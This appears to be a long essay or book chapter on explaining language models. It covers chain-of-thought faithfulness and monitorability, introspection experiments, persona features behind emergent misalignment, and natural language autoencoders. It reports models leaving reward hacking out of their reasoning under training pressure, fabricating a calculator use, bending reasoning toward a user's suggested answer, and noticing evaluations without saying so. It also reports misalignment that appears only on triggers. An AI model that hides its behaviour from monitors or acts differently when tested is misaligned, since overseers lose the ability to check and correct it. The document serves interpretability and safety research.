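In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, participants changed their opinions after writing essays against their own views. They could report their new opinions, but when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave the new opinions again.

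In all these cases people miss a cause. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, or at most 26 per cent if everyone who later claimed to have suspected something is counted.

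Some of the reasons participants gave cannot have been the real ones. One participant mentioned liking earrings, but only the woman in the substituted photograph was wearing them. The researchers also found that explanations of real and swapped choices were equally detailed, emotional and confident, so a listener could not have told them apart from the words alone. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness, and some of the experiments Peters cited were of this type.

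Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of the Nisbett group's studies found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes, and the critics recommended asking under what conditions people have such access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper about the stockings, argues that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report the process, looking at each pair in turn and preferring the feel of the last one, without knowing that the pair's position on the table was a cause of that preference.

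The objection is good, but it limits the value of such reports. Shoppers could accurately describe how they compared the fabric, and a shop owner would still not learn why the right-hand pair sells best. The swapped photographs are also harder to explain this way, because participants' reported reasons were about a face they had rejected. But choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may remember their reasons better when the choice is important, such as buying a house.

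Haiku's explanation of how it added the numbers fits Nisbett and Wilson's account well. It describes the usual method of addition, and would be correct for anyone who used that method.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the 95. A chain of thought, by contrast, is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model then produces the answer from both the question and that reasoning. The written reasoning is therefore part of the computation, much as figures written on paper are part of how a person does a long sum.

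This makes written reasoning more likely to be accurate but doesn't guarantee it. The model can still reach y directly from x and make little use of c. Something in x may also influence c without being mentioned in it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation in some cases but not in others. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. It seems to have guessed, though the researchers could not rule out a computation that their method missed.

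In a third problem, the model was asked to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76. According to the graph, the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggested answer did not affect the model's final answer.

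The model did use the 0.8 to get 4, as the text said, but the text was misleading about where the 0.8 came from. A reader who checked only whether the answer depended on the written steps would have missed this.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three ways to test written reasoning. Researchers can change something in the question that affects the answer and check whether the reasoning reveals the influence. They can choose a problem with few possible solutions and check whether a reader can tell which one the model used. Or they can check whether the reasoning reveals a particular property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

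### How often the text leaves out the cause

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first type of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the figures don't show how often written reasoning on harder problems is incomplete.

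Training can make omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

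If hacks also increased by 26 per cent, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run that Google did not use for any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

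Peters argued that people who state a reason tend to make their later decisions match it. In Google's run, pressure on the stated reasons changed what was stated, but the behavior stayed as bad as before or got worse.

Safety researchers often ask for less than a complete account of the process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For this purpose, a chain of thought can omit most of the computation as long as it reveals what the overseer is looking for. If a model copied its answer, a chain of thought that reveals this is useful to someone checking for cheating, even if it omits half the arithmetic. An accurate account of every line of arithmetic would not help them if it left out the copying.

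By this measure, written reasoning has done fairly well. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read it catch more than monitors that see only a model's actions. The leading models they tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, had called monitoring written reasoning a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for safety.

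We can expect written reasoning to be informative mainly because some problems are too hard to solve without it. A person can add 36 and 59 mentally but needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and the written working then shows most of what they did. Recent models can solve harder problems without written working than earlier ones could. The AI Security Institute measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve this way, and estimated the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the limit was about 6 minutes for earlier models and about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

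*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a related finding. A model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If so, ordinary improvements to pretraining will also reduce how much models have to write down.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content of their reasoning, and took this as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. Models had even less control when they reasoned for longer. The institute reports that recent models are better than their predecessors at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up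 over tens of thousands of words. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more of this control than any current model, which nobody knew because the benchmark for it did not exist when the model came out.

These tests measure what models can do on request, and the institute gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. Present-day reasoning can still be useful to a reader, but results from last year's models are poor evidence about current ones.

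### Whether models can report on their own states

Models can sometimes have access to what goes on inside them, even though Haiku's account of its addition is false. Lindsey and colleagues found one simple case in Haiku, which has features for being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Haiku therefore names a sport for Michael Jordan but declines to name one for "Michael Batkin", whom it has never come across. By changing these features, the researchers could make Haiku act as if it knew things it didn't, or as if it didn't know things it did.

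When the model indicates that it knows an answer, this depends on something internal, which seems to be familiarity with the name. Familiarity is only a rough guide to knowledge. In one example, the model recognized an academic's name and then made up a paper by them.

Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected. The text of the conversation gave no clue to the concept, so the correct reports must have come from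 the activations.

In another experiment, which resembles the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word a mistake. If Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations, as a person might check a photograph against their memory of choosing it. That is a kind of access to its own states, though altering those activations can deceive the model.

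A success rate of 20 per cent is too low to rely on, and noticing that a concept is present is much easier than describing a procedure. No result of this kind shows that a model can report the two paths it uses to add. Tools that translate activations into text may do better, because they don't depend on the model's own account.

### When to trust a description in words

Fluency, detail and confidence don't help us decide whether to trust an explanation, because the participants who defended the wrong photograph gave explanations with all three. It also doesn't help much to know that the explanation would be a good justification. Zerilli and colleagues may be right that a sound reason is enough to justify a decision, but carrying the one is a sound reason to answer 95, and Haiku probably didn't reach the answer that way.

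An explanation deserves more trust if it came before the answer and the answer depends on it. It deserves still more if the system can't do the task without writing out its working, which researchers can test by forbidding written working. Developers also need to know whether training ever rewarded or punished the text, because such pressure can quickly make the text stop matching the behavior, as it did in Google's run. Even then, the explanation may omit a hint or some other influence. Researchers can check for this by varying the suspected influence and seeing whether the text mentions it when the answer changes.

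Which explanation is useful also depends on who is asking. Haiku's explanation suits a pupil who wants to learn addition. An engineer who wants to predict Haiku's mistakes could ask it to write out the sum column by column before answering, then change the carried 1 in the text to a 0 and let the model continue. An answer of 85 would show that the model was using the carry it had written. If it still answered 95, it either corrected the error or had not relied on the written carry, and the engineer would have to look inside the model to find out which.

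## Beliefs, goals and character: describing a model as an agent

Whether Haiku relied on a carried 1 is a question about its procedure. People more often ask what a model believes, what it is trying to do and what kind of character it has. A common objection is that such questions have no answers, because a language model "only predicts the next word" or "only multiplies matrices".

Both descriptions are true, one of the model's first training task and the other of its arithmetic, but the word "only" is a mistake. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner named this mistake the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). It consists of concluding that a system lacks an ability because a less abstract description of its operations is also true. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers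 striking strings, and that a brain can't think because it is a set of neurons firing.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find two errors in the claim about words. The first is to ignore the later stages of training, when developers reward a model for other things, such as answers that people rate as helpful. The second is to mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. In the earlier notation for training, the objective belongs to the procedure *A*, while any goals the model has would belong to the trained function *f*.

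Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, adds that next-word prediction alone gives no clear way to answer simple questions about a model's output. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Saying that Haiku predicted the next word doesn't explain why it chose "rabbit", since the same would be true if the line had ended in "habit". A better explanation is Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Haiku was already considering "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line.

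### What a high-level description has to earn

None of this shows that language models have goals, and some arguments from low-level facts are sound. Millière and Buckner accept such arguments when there is evidence that that kind of system could not have the ability in question. They mention proofs that models with the usual architecture cannot solve certain problems unless developers change the design or the way the model produces its answers.

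It can also be too easy to attribute goals to a system. A thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, but saying so adds nothing for someone who knows about the metal strip and the switch. Under a loose enough definition, almost anything has goals, just as any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if the rules for mapping are loose enough. A description in terms of beliefs and goals therefore has to predict something that a plainer description would miss.

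Millière and Buckner show how to test a more modest claim, that a model represents something. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly with "are", a model has to keep track of the plural subject. Researchers can check whether its activations carry the information that the subject is plural, and whether erasing that information makes the model get the verb wrong. If the model mistakenly writes "is", they can check whether its activations encoded a singular subject, and whether correcting them also corrects the verb. If so, there is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. Researchers could not have worked out which change would repair the error from the description "it predicts the next word".

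Beliefs are harder to find. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. When the researchers tested the probes on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had probably learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

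### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers aim to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, such as that it is hot outside. An attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability (which philosophers call a credence).

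Much current research finds only individual concepts in a model. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even finding a whole proposition would not show the model's attitude towards it. If a lending system represents that a bank often refuses loans to a certain group, a regulator would need to know whether the system believes this or has it as a goal.

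Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A simple log for a chess program would record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, and omitting dormant ones, which it would encode in its weights.

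Four current methods could contribute to such a log, but each falls short:

| Method | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which corrupts a model's activations and restores some of them to see which bring back the answer | Finds where a model seems to store a fact, so that researchers can edit it | Covers one fact at a time, and the edits are fragile |
| Probes | Detect whether a particular proposition holds, such as that a square in the board game Othello has a black piece | Researchers must choose the proposition and know the truth in the training examples |
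| Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list | An open-ended list of active features, many of them concepts | How the concepts combine, and whether the model believes or wants the result |
| Chain of thought | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate, and leaves much out |

Chalmers's example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome shows this fragility. The edited model advises visitors to fly to Rome to see the tower, but if a prompt says that Rome has a tower and asks for its name, the model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would do both. Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, which is that their features may mark habits rather than thoughts. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active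 at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One of these was a feature for sycophancy, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so even a thermostat has goals in this sense. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behavior better, but he defends explanations that use attitudes because people can follow them and because they give reasons and capture patterns that a list of steps would miss. These are good reasons to want a thought log, but checking its entries would require a theory of what makes an internal state a belief rather than a goal, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one.

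### Whether explainability calls for an agent

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the demand for explainable AI may be a reason to describe systems as agents. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why a system did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. An explanation in terms of the system's goals fits this kind of question because it assumes that the system had several options, evaluated them and chose one.

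List counts a system as having free will, in a practical sense, if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. The test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to describe it that way. This test follows Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats the success of the description as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists of, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

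The condition about control is the most useful for comparing levels. When a committee member votes by raising an arm, the intention to vote yes controls the action. The arm would stay down without that intention, and would still go up if the intention were the same but the circumstances slightly different. The exact state of every neuron is too specific to control the action in this way, because the arm would also have gone up with many slightly different neural states. List therefore asks whether a system's goals and representations sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level states do.

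The wish for intelligible explanations is a reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals, as List says, but it isn't evidence that existing systems have them. List contrasts exact microstates with beliefs, but a network's behavior might be controlled by something in between, namely a broad pattern in its activations that researchers can find and adjust. Researchers have found such patterns in models that learned to write bad code.

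### From insecure code to a villain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means training them further, on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their experiment, reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

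The educational examples are the most informative part of the design because they also taught models to write insecure code. If training had instilled only a coding habit, both sets of examples should have had the same result. A description in terms of character accounts for the difference, since an assistant that slips security holes into a customer's program is harming the customer, while one that writes them for a lesson is helping. But this explanation came after the result, so it needed new tests.

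*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that training a model on incorrect answers in many subjects, not just insecure code, could cause emergent misalignment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify features for "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. Amplifying these features made a model misbehave, and suppressing them made it behave better. The toxic feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes indicated that a training procedure would cause misalignment before this was visible in the model's answers, which is the kind of advance prediction a high-level description needs.

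*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

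Researchers can also find such patterns without an autoencoder. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, then prompt it not to, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The difference is called a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activations makes the trait stronger.

The effect is less general than the early reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. These cases were concentrated among the largest models.

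Reversing misalignment may also be less impressive than it first appeared. OpenAI's researchers did it with a small amount of harmless training data, which could suggest that the model had returned to its original character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar rapid recovery that depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the same models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. OpenAI's result may have had a different cause, but this finding weakens the idea that a model has one true character to which it easily returns.

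"Misaligned" also probably doesn't describe a single character. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behavior. Some apparent misalignment is only a loss of ability. If a single character were responsible for every case, the mix of bad behavior should be similar each time. The evidence fits better with several traits that training can change somewhat independently.

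### Translating activations into English

People need a label to interpret a persona feature, and the label may be wrong. Newer tools produce whole sentences instead. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations, such as which language a text is in. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training consists of conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in guessing the text before or after the point the activations came from.

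An oracle can take its cue from the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, receives no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer takes the activation *h* at one point in a text and writes a short description of it. A reconstructor then reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbalizer when *ĥ* is close to *h*. The quality of the reconstruction is

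1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model reading the text "must be 'thinking about'". The autoencoder learns its style of description from these summaries, so mental vocabulary in its output is weak evidence of mental states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, less cautiously describes activations as encoding Claude's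 thoughts.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be false, just as a host can point out a guest as "the man with the champagne" even if his glass contains ginger ale. The autoencoder's errors support this. When it was given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the passage, like this one, hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims did, which suggests that a related falsehood can help identify an activation. They advise readers to look for repeated themes and to distrust specific details.

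### How researchers check the translations

The strongest checks use evidence from outside the autoencoder. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Finding these examples tested the descriptions because the examples existed whether or not the descriptions were right.

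Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line about the carrot and changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme.

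They also tested something closer to a belief. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, odd answers became more common. They took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the internal state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers, since either would respond to the edit the same way. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. In terms of Chalmers's distinction between a proposition and an attitude toward it, the edit shows that information about the reward affects the answer, but not what attitude the model has toward that information. The behavior was also brittle,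 and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The same question arises about whether models know they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned being tested in its own text. It was also counted as aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), both of which were about designing evaluations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate.

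Šekrst and Geld object that a state merely registering artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way as a belief about being tested. One way to tell them apart would be to give the model a realistic prompt with a brief, credible notice that it is a test. The notice should strengthen a belief about being tested but hardly change a state that registers artificial style.

### Describing a state and predicting behavior

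A description could be accurate and still not help anyone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on mistakes and oddities that models produced without special training. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function named randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused the error.

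The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether edits like this one would change a behavior, either from the transcript alone or with the help of activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. The same kinds of tool do help in audits of models that researchers have trained to hide something. An auditor may only need to notice that a suspicious topic is present, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing whether the behavior depends on the feature being edited.

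Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same weakness with a different test, which measured whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. However, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions revealed information in the activations that the model could not report when asked.

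Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding true statements and penalizing false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. With longer training, reconstruction improved but scores fell on some of their tests, including one on whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that identifying an activation and explaining it are different tasks.

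### What could replace a shared human nature

People also judge one another's motives from incomplete evidence. They can do this because, as Hill argued about judges, they share a biology and a long history with the people they judge. Someone who sees a colleague steal from the till can reasonably expect the colleague to lie about it, without any theory of how the colleague's brain works.

A language model has no such biology, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Vetter's villain stories suggest that this gives people some basis for reading its character. In stories, characters who betray people often lie and bully as well, and a model may have learned that these traits go together. But the basis is weak, since a prediction that every model would turn villainous after training on bad data would have been wrong for most of the 12 models in the replication. Human character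 is also more stable, since people who are taught to program badly seldom become tyrannical as a result.

A record of past behavior can partly make up for the lack of a shared nature. If a description of a model's character correctly predicts what the model does in new kinds of situations, people have a reason to rely on that description in similar ones. But further training can make the record out of date, as it can with any explanation of a model.

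A more serious difficulty is that a model's answers can vary with the wording of a prompt. Millière and Buckner report Goldstein and Levinstein's view that models may therefore lack stable beliefs. Chalmers replies that people are unreliable too, and that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt may be making different judgments at different times. Even if these verdicts count as judgments, their variation is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the next answer.

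Training against bad behavior can make it depend more on context. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three methods developers use to prevent misalignment. The methods reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts. A tester who didn't use a trigger would have concluded that the model had a good character.

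People's behavior also varies with the situation, but we know roughly what to watch for, such as drink, fatigue or bad company. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and a trigger may be a detail of the training data that no human would think relevant. If researchers can find the trigger, they can describe the model's character conditionally, for example as honest except when a prompt resembles the insecure code. This description is less simple than "honest", but it predicts the model's behavior better. If they can't find the trigger, "honest" describes only the model's behavior on the prompts they tried.

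Developers might be able to find triggers by monitoring persona features during ordinary use and seeing which prompts activate them. But this would work only if the same few features underlie the bad behavior in every context, and the varied patterns in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* are a reason to doubt that.

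## Which level safety work needs: the dispute among interpretability researchers

Developers who monitor persona features rely on broad patterns in a model's activations, without knowing how individual weights produce them. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether this kind of knowledge is enough to keep AI systems safe. Some want a complete account of a network, built from its parts. Others think a complete account is unachievable or that safety doesn't require one. Two of the best-known teams have changed their plans since 2025.

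### From the parts upward

The most ambitious goal is to read a network the way a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this as a hope for a global description, one that doesn't depend on context. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 covers a single prompt, but the weights are the same for every prompt. A global description would be very useful for safety because researchers could look for a dangerous procedure without first finding an input that triggers it.

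Turner and colleagues describe two obstacles. The first is that a single neuron often contributes to several features, so researchers have to translate the network into features and calculate how strongly the features affect each other. The second would remain even if the translation were perfect. A model has to pass many features through a narrow channel, which creates connections between unrelated features that Turner and colleagues call interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections join features that were never active together in millions of pieces of text. Someone who read only the weights could mistake these connections for working parts of the program. To tell interference from working connections, researchers need to know which inputs the model actually receives, so the description is no longer fully independent of context.

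Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the first obstacle is mostly an illusion. Neurons with unrelated jobs are usually explained by superposition, in which a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

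Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on how finely one divides jobs. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which a strict judge could count as two or three jobs. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing whether to partner with Goodfire or buy it.

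If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip a difficult and error-prone translation, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Every transistor in the games console had a clear job, yet the standard methods of neuroscience did not reveal how the processor worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cammarata, because a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* is more informative about the task than a transistor is, but a list of clear parts is still only the start of an explanation. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook make this criticism of explainable AI in general. They argue that dividing a system into pieces does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They propose coordinating many methods, as biologists do to work out how an organism functions.

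### From the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the bottom-up program more thoroughly. They write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behavior because the field started from a flawed assumption, and argue that researchers should study complex systems from the top down.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) support this view with the example of a flock of birds. Each bird follows rules such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors", which nobody could discover by studying a single bird. Likewise, someone who examined one neuron at a time might never notice a pattern that exists only across thousands of them. But the example supports the view less than it first seems to, because the rule describes what each bird does. Explaining the flock still requires looking at the birds, while they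 are flying together.

Top-down researchers also look inside models. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, which he and his colleagues classify as a top-down method. Researchers use it to find and edit patterns of activation that represent concepts, much as they do with persona vectors. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how large a pattern researchers should begin with. Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstate the failure of the other approach, since researchers gained an insight into Haiku's behavior by tracing features and finding the two paths it uses for addition.

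Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field can dismiss the charge of reductionism because mechanisms are nested and no one level is the truly mechanistic one. An explanation of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but the firing has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. They add that researchers shouldn't expect to find a single correct way to divide a network, because a division is useful for some purposes and not for others. This is a good defense of the word "mechanistic", but it doesn't answer the practical complaint that researchers have spent years on small parts and have too little to show for it.

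He and colleagues want researchers to work at several levels and let the results at each limit the possibilities at the others. They illustrate this with deception:

| Level | Questions about a model that deceives |
|---|---|
| Computational | What does deception achieve for the model, and which inputs and internal states lead it to lie? |
| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and an intention to deceive, and how do the two combine to produce its answer? |
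| Implementation | Which parts carry these representations, and are they in one place or spread through the network? |

He and colleagues found that most research had concentrated on the last of the three levels and relatively neglected the first. This matters because researchers can't identify a circuit as a deception circuit until someone has decided what counts as deceiving. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data, or plays a liar in a story at the user's request, may use some of the same components as a model that misleads its user. He and colleagues ask each study to be clear about which level its main claim concerns, but not to cover all three.

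### The turn to practical tasks

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time workers are trying to reverse-engineer networks. With so few people, their choice of problems matters a good deal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, says the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a task on current models that would show progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

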